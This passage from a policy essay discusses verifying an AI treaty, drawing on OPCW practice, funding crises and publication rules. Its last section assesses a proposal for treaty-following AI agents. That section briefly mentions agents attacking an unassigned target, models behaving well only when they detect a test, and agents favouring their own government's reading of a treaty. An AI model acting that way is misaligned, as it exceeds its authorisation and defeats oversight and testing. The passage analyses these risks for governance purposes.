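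How often an unsupported charge is true depends on investigators' access. In an invented example, 20 of 100 charges are true, and investigators find no support for 76 of the 80 false ones. If poor access makes them miss 12 of the true charges as well, 88 charges are unsupported, and 14% of those are true. If good access cuts the misses to two, only 3% of the unsupported charges are true.

A panel should grade an accusation "unsupported" only if investigators got the access they asked for. An overworked inspectorate will be tempted to use that grade to clear its backlog. If the accused refused access, the panel should grade the accusation "undetermined" and state the refusal beside the grade. The agreed penalty for refusing access should still apply. The panel should also list what it checked, because an accuser with few satellites or spies may have had a sound suspicion but no means of proving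 it.

### What to publish

Outsiders can judge a grade only if they can see how investigators reached it. The OPCW's Deputy Director-General explained in the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) that its policy tries to balance disclosure against protecting states' secrets. That policy mainly covers what members must show the OPCW and how it guards the information. An AI agreement should also specify what the public can see. Investigators could publish their formulas, software, chip counts and error ranges by default, and withhold model weights, customers' names and anything that identifies a witness. They should give the reason for each omission, and a reviewer from outside the team should check it.

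Investigators who disagree with the result should be able to publish their reasons in the report, with the majority's reply beside them. Judges at the International Court of Justice already publish separate opinions, and the court's rulings still bind the parties. Readers of the 2019 Douma report could then have weighed the engineering assessment, which was later leaked, against the majority's reply. But a government might press an investigator from its own country to dissent. Publishing dissents without names would reduce that pressure, as would requiring each dissent to identify a specific error or evidence that the majority ignored.

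Investigators should be equally open about their mistakes. If they find one, they should correct it within days, keep the old version available, and say whether the grade changes. Accused states will quote every correction as proof of incompetence, but a mistake that someone else exposes would do more harm.

Third countries also need something shorter than a technical report. The OPCW works in six languages, which leaves out others such as Portuguese, Hindi, Indonesian and Swahili. A two-page summary in the main languages of every member would cost little, and it should appear on the same day as the full report, before either side's version spreads. Members should agree on translations of the five grades in advance, since a careless translator could easily turn "unsupported" into "false".

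### Paying for investigations

A member can weaken an inspectorate without winning a vote, by not paying its contributions. OPCW members decide on the budget by vote, so a single objector cannot block it. In 2021 the budget passed by 102 to 12 with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. In late 2026 the OPCW was short about €20 million. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias that July, ordered a pause in operations from 1 December that applied to every division, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

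The American share for 2026 was €17 million, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If the United States paid nothing between October and late November, its €13.6 million debt made up about two thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve, about five weeks of its budget. The announced pause covered deployments to Syria, where inspectors were preparing to destroy newly discovered weapons. Dallafior also warned that planned operations would stop from 1 January if the money did not arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

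The United States may not have been trying to influence an investigation. The Trump administration has left many of its dues to international bodies unpaid, and the State Department said it valued both the OPCW's mission and efficient spending, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026). But unpaid dues affect an inspectorate the same way whatever the motive, and a state under investigation could stop paying to influence the outcome.

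Voluntary gifts are a poor substitute. In November Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, but both gifts were for particular purposes and could not fill the gap in the general budget, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). Earmarked money also lets donors choose which cases get attention. Limiting any one member's share of the budget would help more. The United States pays about 20% of the OPCW's budget. Had its share been 10%, the same failure to pay would have cost about €6.6 million, which the reserve could have covered. But other members would have to pay more in normal years, and some would object.

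### AI agents that follow a treaty

Some disputes would never arise if AI systems refused to break the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes that states build AI agents to carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, work out what they mean and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk exceeded an agreed level.

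This could help with cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, where agents attacked a target nobody had assigned them. According to the article, other governments will often be unable to tell whether a state ordered such an attack, and may assume that it did. Reliable refusals would prevent some of these incidents and might reduce the need for intrusive inspections. They would help much less with a compute cap, because people can start a banned training run without using an agent.

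The article gives many reasons why the technology is not ready. Language models still invent legal sources, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached an answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law without having used it. Models may also behave well only when they detect a test. Even rare errors matter at scale. If a country's agents made a million treaty-related decisions a day and got 99.9% right, 1,000 would still be wrong.

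Such agents could also create new disputes. Developers often train models in ways that encourage answers their users will like, so American and Chinese agents might each read an ambiguous clause in their own government's favour. Both governments would also have to prove that the agents they deployed were the ones inspectors had tested, which is as hard as verifying any other secret model. If an attack hit a protected power grid, the victim might still be unable to show whose agent had done it, or whether an AI agent was involved.

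One of the article's legal suggestions would be useful much sooner. A treaty could make a government responsible for any AI system deployed under its jurisdiction or control, whether or not an official ordered what the system did. Investigators would still have to trace an attack to its source, but once they had, the government could no longer escape responsibility by saying that nobody ordered it.
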